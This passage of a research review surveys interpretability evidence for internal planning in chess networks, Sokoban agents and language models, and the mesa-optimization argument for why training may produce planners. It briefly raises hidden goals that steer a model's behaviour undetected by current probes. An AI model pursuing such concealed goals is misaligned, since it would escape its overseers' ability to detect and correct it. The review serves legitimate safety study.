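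*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) fits this picture, though the test is indirect. It examined another chess transformer, Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as input. Litman disabled each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered for a move. Raising the rating moved this average deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 layers for forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. For checkmates, the shift beyond that of the best alternative move was similar for mates in one, two and three moves, whereas longer mates might be expected to shift more if playing well took extra layers for each future move. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, so the effect is not specific to look-ahead. However, Litman measured how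 depth changes with the rating, not how many layers a mate in three requires.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The network might have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as a single pattern, in which case h4 would matter because it is part of that pattern. Some evidence counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Leela has heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, and the layer-12 head responds to similar arrangements at different points in a line, which suggests that the network combines reusable parts instead of recognising whole combinations. But a general search would treat a recapture like any other move, whereas the effects in Leela nearly disappear for some recaptures. The network may have learned several specialised forms of look-ahead, each for a common kind of tactic.

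### Several moves at once

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per position, so their results could not show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles where Leela chose each of two good first moves with a probability of about one half. Overwriting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. For example, if the second line depended on a later move to e5, overwriting e5 would make Leela more likely to choose the first line.

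We would expect this result from a network that weighs two plans, but a simpler process would also produce it. Leela turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering the score of one move automatically raises the probability of the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network takes account of what follows each candidate move, but it does not show that the network compares the two lines before its final step. The layer-12 head also appears to handle each line separately when both contain the A, A, C pattern.

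In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this separation across a whole network. They used BT4, a different version of Leela that also has 15 layers. They approximated each layer's computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any square. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "squares that the opponent's rook defends". For each candidate move, they removed features one at a time and recorded which removals most changed the move's probability. They call the resulting network of influential features a reasoning pathway.

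Three measurements compare the pathways of the network's two favourite moves. Path overlap takes the 100 most influential features for each move, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and calculates the share they have in common:

$$O(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

Path cohesion is the average effect that removing an earlier feature has on later features in the same pathway. Path coupling is the corresponding effect on features in the other move's pathway.

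The average overlap was 7.05 percent in ordinary positions, compared with 0.17 percent for features chosen at random. It was 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, by at least 80 percentage points, overlap was only 1.63 percent, cohesion was 67.1 percent and coupling was 1.8 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. That is a reasonable description of the separate pathways, but the results from these positions provide little evidence about how the network weighs serious rivals, because the second move had a probability of at most 10 percent. When the gap was 20 points or less, the overlap was 8.39 percent, which is still low.

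The network's design probably explains some of the separation between pathways for different moves. Each move's score comes from its own pair of squares, which favors gathering the evidence for different moves in different places during training. A network with parallel pathways could be searching, or it could be scoring each move by learned rules and picking the highest score. To tell which, researchers would need to identify what the network computes when it evaluates a line of moves, and none of the three studies of Leela does this in general.

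Lin and colleagues trace some individual decisions in detail. In one position, BT4 finds a mate in two that begins with the same knight move to g6 and ends with a rook on h4. The traced pathway includes features for the black pawn that defends g6 and for a rook attack from h4, and a feature in a late layer carries the information about the rook back to g6. This agrees with the earlier result, although the network and method are different.

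In another position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. A search that tried every move and checked for mate would find this immediately, but BT4 gives the move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gives a higher probability to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 percent. Such cases, in which something else outweighs a winning line, also bear on whether the network has a coherent objective.

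BT4 nevertheless does well on most mate puzzles in a single pass. Its accuracy falls from 99.6 percent on mates in one to 89.0 percent on mates in three and 70.7 percent on mates in five.

### How far the chess results extend

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5 percent of their initial set of puzzles, choosing ones where look-ahead was likely to help. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and in quieter ones it may rely mostly on rules of thumb. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela failed, because they would not have known which line to look for. The results therefore can't show how often Leela looks ahead along a bad line.

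No one has recovered a complete algorithm from Leela, as researchers have for how the DRC extends, prunes and chooses paths. The chess studies identify some of the parts and show that interfering with them changes the move Leela chooses. Lin and colleagues trace whole pathways, but only for one position and one move at a time. The features they use only approximate the original layers, and the researchers cannot always interpret them.

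Jenner and colleagues also warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. A single reply can refute a move that looks excellent, the rules are fixed, and the whole board is visible. These features and Leela's training on search results make look-ahead more likely to be found in Leela, so it is a poor guide to how common look-ahead is in other networks.

### A single pass in Sokoban

A ResNet trained on Sokoban avoids one of these problems, because it learns from reward and has no search results to imitate. It is also a single-pass network, so it must work out any plan again from every new board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks of layers and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as their DRC.

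Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet as a supplementary result, but they studied the DRC far more thoroughly. Their DRC with nine layers and one tick gives a better idea of how a plan might form across layers. Probes could reliably read the agent's future steps only in layers 8 and 9, and its future box pushes only in layers 6 to 8, whereas in the standard three-layer DRC they could read the plan in every layer. The nine-layer network thus seems to build much of its plan during a single pass. However, its memory can also carry information over from earlier moves, so it is not a pure test of single-pass planning.

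Taufeeque and colleagues could reproduce only one of their main findings in their ResNet, namely that it represents a plan and that editing the representation affects what the agent does. They do not report that the ResNet's plan improves with extra time, that it paces to gain time, or that it can be adapted to larger boards. (One sentence in their paper gives the number of the pacing finding as the one reproduced, but this appears to be a misprint, since their introduction names the plan.)

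The first two absences are expected, because a network without memory performs the same computation whenever it sees the same board, so waiting or walking in a circle can't improve its plan. These absences aren't evidence against the ResNet having a plan, but they leave researchers without some of the evidence that made the case for planning in the DRC so convincing. With the ResNet, researchers have to rely on probes and interventions within a single pass, as they do with Leela.

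## Planning in language models trained to predict the next token

A Sokoban agent's reward depends on where its moves lead, and Leela learned from the results of searches that had looked ahead. The basic training of a language model seems to provide neither incentive. Developers take a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

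$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Each term in the training loss scores the prediction of one token from the tokens before it. The model's mistakes don't affect its later predictions in the same text, because each prediction starts from the real text and not from the model's own output. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", it still predicts the next word from "an". Hanna and Ameisen mention this practice, called teacher forcing, as a possible reason why language models don't plan more. A model trained this way could improvise, writing a line of verse word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

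The next token often depends on later ones. "An" is right only before a vowel sound, so a model has to anticipate the word after it to predict the article well. People also planned much of the text that models learn from, as when a poet picks a rhyme and writes the line to lead up to it. A model that imitates such text is like Leela, which imitated a planner. Later positions can also use what the model computed at earlier ones, so ordinary training reinforces computations that help predict later tokens, unless researchers deliberately remove that part of the training signal.

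### When a represented word is a plan

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that happens in a model's activations but not in its text. Suppose the model has read $n$ tokens and represents a token or concept $t$ that it has not yet written.

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at a position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words before $t$ that prepare for it.

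In their example, a model writing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets only the first condition. Once the model has read "Texas", its activations may already represent Austin, and a probe could detect this. Removing the representation might even stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it has retrieved the fact early without using it to choose the next word. Decoding a future word therefore does not establish planning, even if the decoded information is shown to affect that word.

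Early studies mostly decoded information about future tokens from a model's activations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun et al., 2023) showed that the activations at a single token carry some information about several later tokens. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) made much broader claims, using probes trained on the activations that a model computes from a prompt before it writes any of its answer. The probes predicted how long the answer would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They beat chance in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and still worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on. The paper counts any such success as "response planning".

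Predicting a model's answer from its representation of the prompt is not enough to show that the model planned the answer. In these experiments the models always output their most probable token, so the prompt determined the whole answer. Any sufficiently detailed representation of the prompt therefore carries information about the answer, even if the model has not worked the answer out. For example, a probe might predict that the animal in a story will be a cow only because the representation encodes the story's farm setting.

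Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In several models, including one that Dong and colleagues had used, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in the first story in less than 10 percent of cases, and most of the time the animal did not change. The words before the animal also fit many other animals, as in "a small, curious fox". The intervention shows that the information the probe used at that token mostly did not determine the animal, but it covered only one token, so it can't rule out a plan spread over several.

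### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated parts of the network with 30 million features, similar to those that Lin and colleagues later used for BT4. They traced which features promoted which others on a given prompt, then checked the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in Haiku itself.

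When researchers asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found important features at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, combining the rhyme with the sense of the line when it reached the last word.

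When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. They also traced what had produced the word "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. Haiku had used the planned ending to choose an earlier word, as the second condition requires. Steering the same features at any token other than the line break had no effect on the ending.

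In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or for "green" at the line break. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to its last word well. Other lines did this less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. The 70 percent measures only forward planning, since it counts final words and not how well the line leads up to them.

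Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had improvised the other poems or had planned them in a way their features did not capture. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their case studies as existence proofs.

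Haiku had two candidate endings active at once when looking ahead, which is part of what search requires. But the experiments do not show that Haiku worked out a line for each ending and compared the lines. It may have followed whichever candidate was more active, much as the DRC follows the stronger of two competing paths.

### Choosing an article before its noun

Planning is hard to measure in couplets because many second lines would work. Hanna and Ameisen therefore began by testing whether models plan just one word beyond the next. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". Of their 458 examples, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". They tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

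All five models predicted "a" in over 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models also predicted "a" when "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes got "an" right, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80 percent of the time.

The smaller models' failures don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge. In a second task, models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller ones continued with "are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they had to write it, but they did not use it to choose the verb.

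Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun that were active before the article. For example, an "accountant" feature activated other features that promoted "an". Where a model had correctly predicted "an", the researchers set the planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had failed to predict "an", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can predict it without a plan.

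The "accountant" feature might produce the same results more simply, by promoting "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but kept all the model's other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so they depend largely on the intermediate features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression, in which case choosing "an" would already be starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the planning features also appear in the dog task, where "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a single expression.

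The same models did worse in Spanish, where they had to choose "el" or "la" to match an upcoming noun. None got "la" right more than 60 percent of the time, and interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. In Chinese, the measure word (like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread") depends on the noun that follows. In a set of ten sentences, the researchers swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another. This produced the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, with larger models generally at the upper end.

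### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but usually by a different method from Haiku's. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Features that detect an approaching line end later became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieved the rhyming sound from there and used it to choose the last word.

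When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The rest of the second line often changed too. To test whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and had the model generate it again, still steering it toward the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme no more often after the new wording than after the original. The second condition was therefore not met, because the intervention changed the intermediate words without making them better preparation for the rhyme.

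Ma and Rui studied where models store the rhyme in a couplet. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better. The models therefore gather information about the rhyme when writing a couplet, and do not store the same information about every later word.

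The patching experiments mentioned earlier showed that only Gemma-3-27B uses this information at the line break. Ma and Rui used five pairs of couplets and generated 20 completions per pair. Overwriting the line break at the most effective layer redirected 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 78 percent). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded at any layer. The table shows a related test that overwrote every layer at once, at either the line break or the last word of the first line.

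| Model | New rhyme after overwriting the last word (%) | New rhyme after overwriting the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Around layer 30, the position where an intervention works shifts from the last word to the line break.

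Overwriting the last word of the first line would change the rhyme even in a model that improvised it at the last moment, so the high figures for that word are not evidence of planning. The near-zero figures for the line break don't show that the other models improvise, because a model could use the last word of the first line at every step of the second to choose its words. Telling planning from improvisation requires examining the words between the rhymes.

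Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ight". For each pair of groups, they computed a steering vector

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_2 - \bar{h}_1),$$

where $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the average activations at the end of lines from the first and the second group. Adding $s$ at the end of a first line changed the rhyme in every model. It also changed the wording. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

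In their main test of backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word again. If the model had written the second line without regard to the rhyme, it should not favour rhyming words once the first line is gone. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance would predict. When the researchers had steered the model toward a different rhyme group, the new word belonged to that group at a similar rate. They conclude that latent planning is universal in these models and begins at 1 billion parameters.

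This seems to contradict the Qwen-3 results, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer, so their model could get the rhyme from the first line even if it prepared for the rhyme poorly or not at all in the second. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so they could detect much weaker preparation. They may also have detected the subject of the lines, since first lines that end in "-ight" are perhaps more often about light and night, and a second line on the same subject would favour such words without any plan for a rhyme. Steering only partly removes this problem, because a vector averaged over these lines can carry their subject as well as their sound.

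The preparation also seems to be short. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information forward from the end of the first line. In four closely analysed couplets, these heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering on the next word. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but they mostly influence the output near the end, where the model chooses between phrases such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of similarly short preparation in a minority of their couplets, where a feature for "night" was already active while the model wrote "in the". When they steered the 14-billion-parameter model with such features in ordinary prose, only about 10 percent of its outputs were coherent, contained the target word and led up to it.

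### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe a test for planning that is meant to work on any text, not only on narrow tasks such as rhyming and choosing articles. They count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

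Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model apparently improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku planned its own. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36.

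One of the 13 problems was to sort a list of pairs by the second element. Python numbers elements from zero, so the solution needs a "1" near its end. A feature for this "1" was active while the model wrote the comma that opens the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The comma was useful only because of what would follow it, so this is a reasonable example of backward planning.

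A second example is less convincing. To compute a tetrahedral number, the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to a feature on the word "find" in the instructions. These models read from left to right, so at that word the model had apparently not yet read what it was supposed to find. The feature may have been necessary for the solution, but it can't have been a plan for this formula when it first became active. Researchers who test for planning by suppressing features can therefore mistake something a solution depends on for a plan.

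### How much comes from instruction tuning

Most of these models had further training after learning to predict the next token. Developers usually add instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond helpfully to requests and may include reinforcement learning. Haiku is a finished commercial product, and Hanna and Ameisen ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3. Ma and Rui do not specify which versions they used. The planning in these experiments might therefore come partly from the later training.

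Comparisons with base models, which have not had this tuning, suggest that tuning is not the main source of planning. Maar and colleagues also found the effects of steering in base models, though tuned models usually scored higher. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better at predicting "an" than tuned models of the same size. In the dog task, only the tuned models reliably predicted "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does better on the kind of text it was trained on.

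Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the 24 problems they had classified. It solved all 11 on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. They had selected problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model was bound to look worse overall, and the planning problems may have been harder. The base model's features on the tetrahedral problem are more informative than these scores. Some promoted the correct "2", but others promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model produced the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the selection of plans but does not create planning.

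So next-token training alone can produce planning over short distances. This supports premise 1 in a second kind of system, one much closer to the general assistants people want to build.

### What grows with scale

Besides the results for "an", several other measures increase with model size. Ma and Rui found that the advantage of a probe at the line break over one at the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families, the line-break probe had a clear advantage only in the largest models. Dong and colleagues also found that their probes worked better on larger models within a family, although this is evidence only about what probes can decode from a model.

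One reading of this trend is that planning is a general ability at an early stage, and that larger models will plan more often and further ahead. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models fit this reading because they had planning features that worked when researchers amplified them, but too few were active when the models failed. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their errors. If so, further training and larger networks should produce more planning.

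The same results also fit the view that models learn a collection of separate skills. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and describe the models' abilities as piecemeal. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for rhymes contribute little when a model answers questions. Size also does not reliably predict where a model plans. Steering at the line break works well in Gemma-2-9B, but overwriting the line break does almost nothing in Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost eight times as large. On this view, a larger model has room for more skills, each useful in a situation that is common in text.

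The second reading fits the present evidence better. The experiments mainly show that larger models plan a few words ahead more reliably, and none measured whether larger models also plan further ahead. Haiku's plan for a whole line is the longest clear example, but Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so the example can't be used to relate planning distance to size.

This supports the reply that today's planning is shallow, but only for plans to write a specific word, sound or symbol, since those are the only plans these interventions tested for. A plan to reach a conclusion or steer a conversation might have no such target, so these methods could easily miss it. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point about hidden goals that influence a model's behaviour without producing one telltale word.

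None of these studies covers a frontier model released in 2026. The largest open model they tested has 72 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one is Haiku, from 2024. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a way to plan that doesn't depend on hidden activations.

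## Why training produces planning that nobody asked for

Gradient descent keeps changes that improve the score, so a network learns to plan only if planning, or some step towards it, helps more than the alternatives do. Premise 2 is that this happened in the networks described so far, and premise 3 is that it will happen in useful general systems too. Both need an account of when planning improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues offered one in 2019, before researchers had read plans from inside these networks.

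### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

To perform well reliably, a system has to rule out a lot of bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues measure how much is ruled out in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it when it runs by searching for a good action in the situation it faces.

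A tuned rule has to work in every situation where the network will apply it, but a search only has to find a good action for the present one, even if training never covered it. A search procedure can also be much shorter than the list of responses it replaces. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a lot of information, but a program that solves any maze can be short. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training process with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze, though they say it is less clear how far realistic training methods favour optimizers.

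They turn the first advantage into a formula. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can apply, $x$ the optimization that the network does for itself in each instance, and $f(x)$ the amount that training must spend to build a network capable of this. The best division is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

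Training has to spread the remaining $P - f(x)$ over all $N$ instances. The network's own search isn't divided this way, because the network runs it afresh on each instance. Building more search is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit of search takes fewer than $N$ bits of training.

Nobody knows the real $f$. For illustration, let $f(x) = x^2/4$, so that each further bit increases $f$ by more than the last. The optimum is then $x = 2N$, where $f(x) = N^2$, as long as $N^2$ does not exceed the limit $P$. In the table, $P = 10{,}000$.

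| Instances, $N$ | Spent on building search | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9,999 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search adds only 1 percent to the total, and a small obstacle could keep training from finding it. With 100 instances, search doubles the total and takes up the whole budget.

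Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They treat a bit of tuning and a bit of search as equally useful, and they assume that training finds the best division between them. They also assume that the optimization needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on $N$, on the grounds that such procedures look much the same in any environment. The computation available to the network also limits $x$.

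The most important assumption is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, so that tuning for one instance does nothing for the others. In practice, many rules carry over, such as "Don't push a box into a corner unless there is a target there", which is good advice in every Sokoban level. The relevant $N$ is therefore something more like the number of situations that need different rules, which could be far smaller than the total number of situations. Someone who rejects premise 3 can accept the formula and argue that this number stays low even for general tasks.

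### How far learned evaluations can replace search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that games like chess can perhaps be solved adequately only by searching during play, so an ordinary network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning after a given move. The training values came from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, which spent 50 milliseconds on each move. The largest dataset held 15.3 billion such values, or about 8,864 days of Stockfish computation. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without exploring the opponent's replies.

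The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result. A tournament between programs shows how much search still adds. For AlphaZero and Leela, which learned by playing against themselves, the column without search gives the rating of the network that evaluates positions. The tournament ratings are not comparable with the rating against humans.

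| Program | Without tree search | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | not tested | 2711 |

Search adds 440 Elo points to Leela's rating and 478 to AlphaZero's, and the transformer remains 412 points below the engine that supplied its training values. Its gains from size were also shrinking. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling the size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a different architecture or better training methods instead of a larger model.

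These results count against the idea that strong play requires an explicit search, but they don't show that the network has no internal look-ahead. "Searchless" describes the program around the network, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in another chess transformer that plays without a tree search. The searchless transformer had also learned from an enormous amount of search that Stockfish had done beforehand, so $P$ in the formula was very large and much of it came from Stockfish's planning.

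Learned evaluations can override look-ahead in a network that has both. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports Sandmann and colleagues' finding that a Leela network often computes the winning move of a puzzle in its middle layers, then replaces it with a safer move in the last layer. Counteracting this late bias restored most of the suppressed wins. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) likewise argues that learned priors override look-ahead in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. A likely reason is that Leela's training rewarded agreement with how often a tree search had visited each move, which *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out is only a rough guide to the best move for a network playing without search. If so, training favoured look-ahead only as far as it helped the network match those visit frequencies. That fits premise 2, but it also means that a network can compute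 a good plan and not follow it.

### What competence at many goals requires

In chess the goal never changes, so an evaluation learned in one game is useful in the next. An assistant or a household robot may get a new goal with every request. Knowing what each action leads to helps with all of these goals, even when knowing how good a situation is for one goal doesn't help with another.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest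 sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

For any $n > 1$, the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

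For example, suppose an action has a 50 percent chance of leading to some state. From an agent that is optimal for all goals up to depth 51, one can recover that probability to within 10 percentage points. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, the same accuracy requires goals up to depth 101. For rare outcomes, the error can be large relative to the probability being estimated, so an imperfect agent need not have learned them.

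In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, one goal is to press button A and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pulls, and the other is to press button B and then have it open on more than $k$. A competent agent presses B when $k$ is low and A when $k$ is high. If it switches at around $k = 70$, the door must open about 70 percent of the time. The proof needs only $n$ goals of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

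Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because each one failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to pursue deeper goals.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even if such a myopic agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. A myopic agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one. (This is a result about goals that end after one step. It does not show what a network learns when training gives credit only for immediate outputs.)

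A world model can be recovered from an agent's policy even if the agent does not plan. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it would apply even to an enormous lookup table that gave the right action for each goal, although such a table is not a mesa-optimizer. The theorem also does not imply that the agent has an objective of its own, because the goals come from outside.

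Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The extended proof requires very little planning. In the partly hidden environments, an agent can do as well as possible on the proof's goals by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. To choose that action, it only has to work out which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold in such environments if agents were penalized for taking longer, because random movement would then no longer be good enough.

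The theorem gives premise 3 some indirect support. An agent that is competent at many multi-step goals has to acquire the information a planner would use, which probably makes planning easier to learn. In the Sokoban network, the kernels that encode how a position changes also lengthen the network's plans. But another network could store this information in a form that no planning procedure could easily use.

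### When training fails to find a search procedure

Even if planning would improve a network's performance, training may not reach it. Gradient descent improves the network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a partial search procedure may be no better than none. Training can therefore produce a mesa-optimizer only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way.

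Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether small transformers can learn to search. Each problem gave the network a start and a goal among points joined by one-way links, and the network had to name the next point on a route to the goal. A network trained on simple random graphs, where one or two steps of look-ahead usually suffice, did poorly on problems that needed five steps. They then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at every distance and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on this set solved almost every new problem.

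For each point, this network stores which other points can be reached from it. Every layer merges these records, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. The network follows many branches at once and selects the one that leads to the goal. This is closer to search than anything established in Leela, although the network only has to find a route that works and does not rank routes by quality.

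With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn more reliably. Having the networks write out the steps of the search reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues used very small models and say that much larger ones, or training that moves from easy problems to hard ones, might succeed.

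The order and mixture of problems seems to matter a great deal. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead out from the start and the goal lies at the end of one. The model has to name the first point on the right chain without writing any reasoning. They trained each model on chains of a single length, so it never saw an easier version of the problem, and scored only the final answer.

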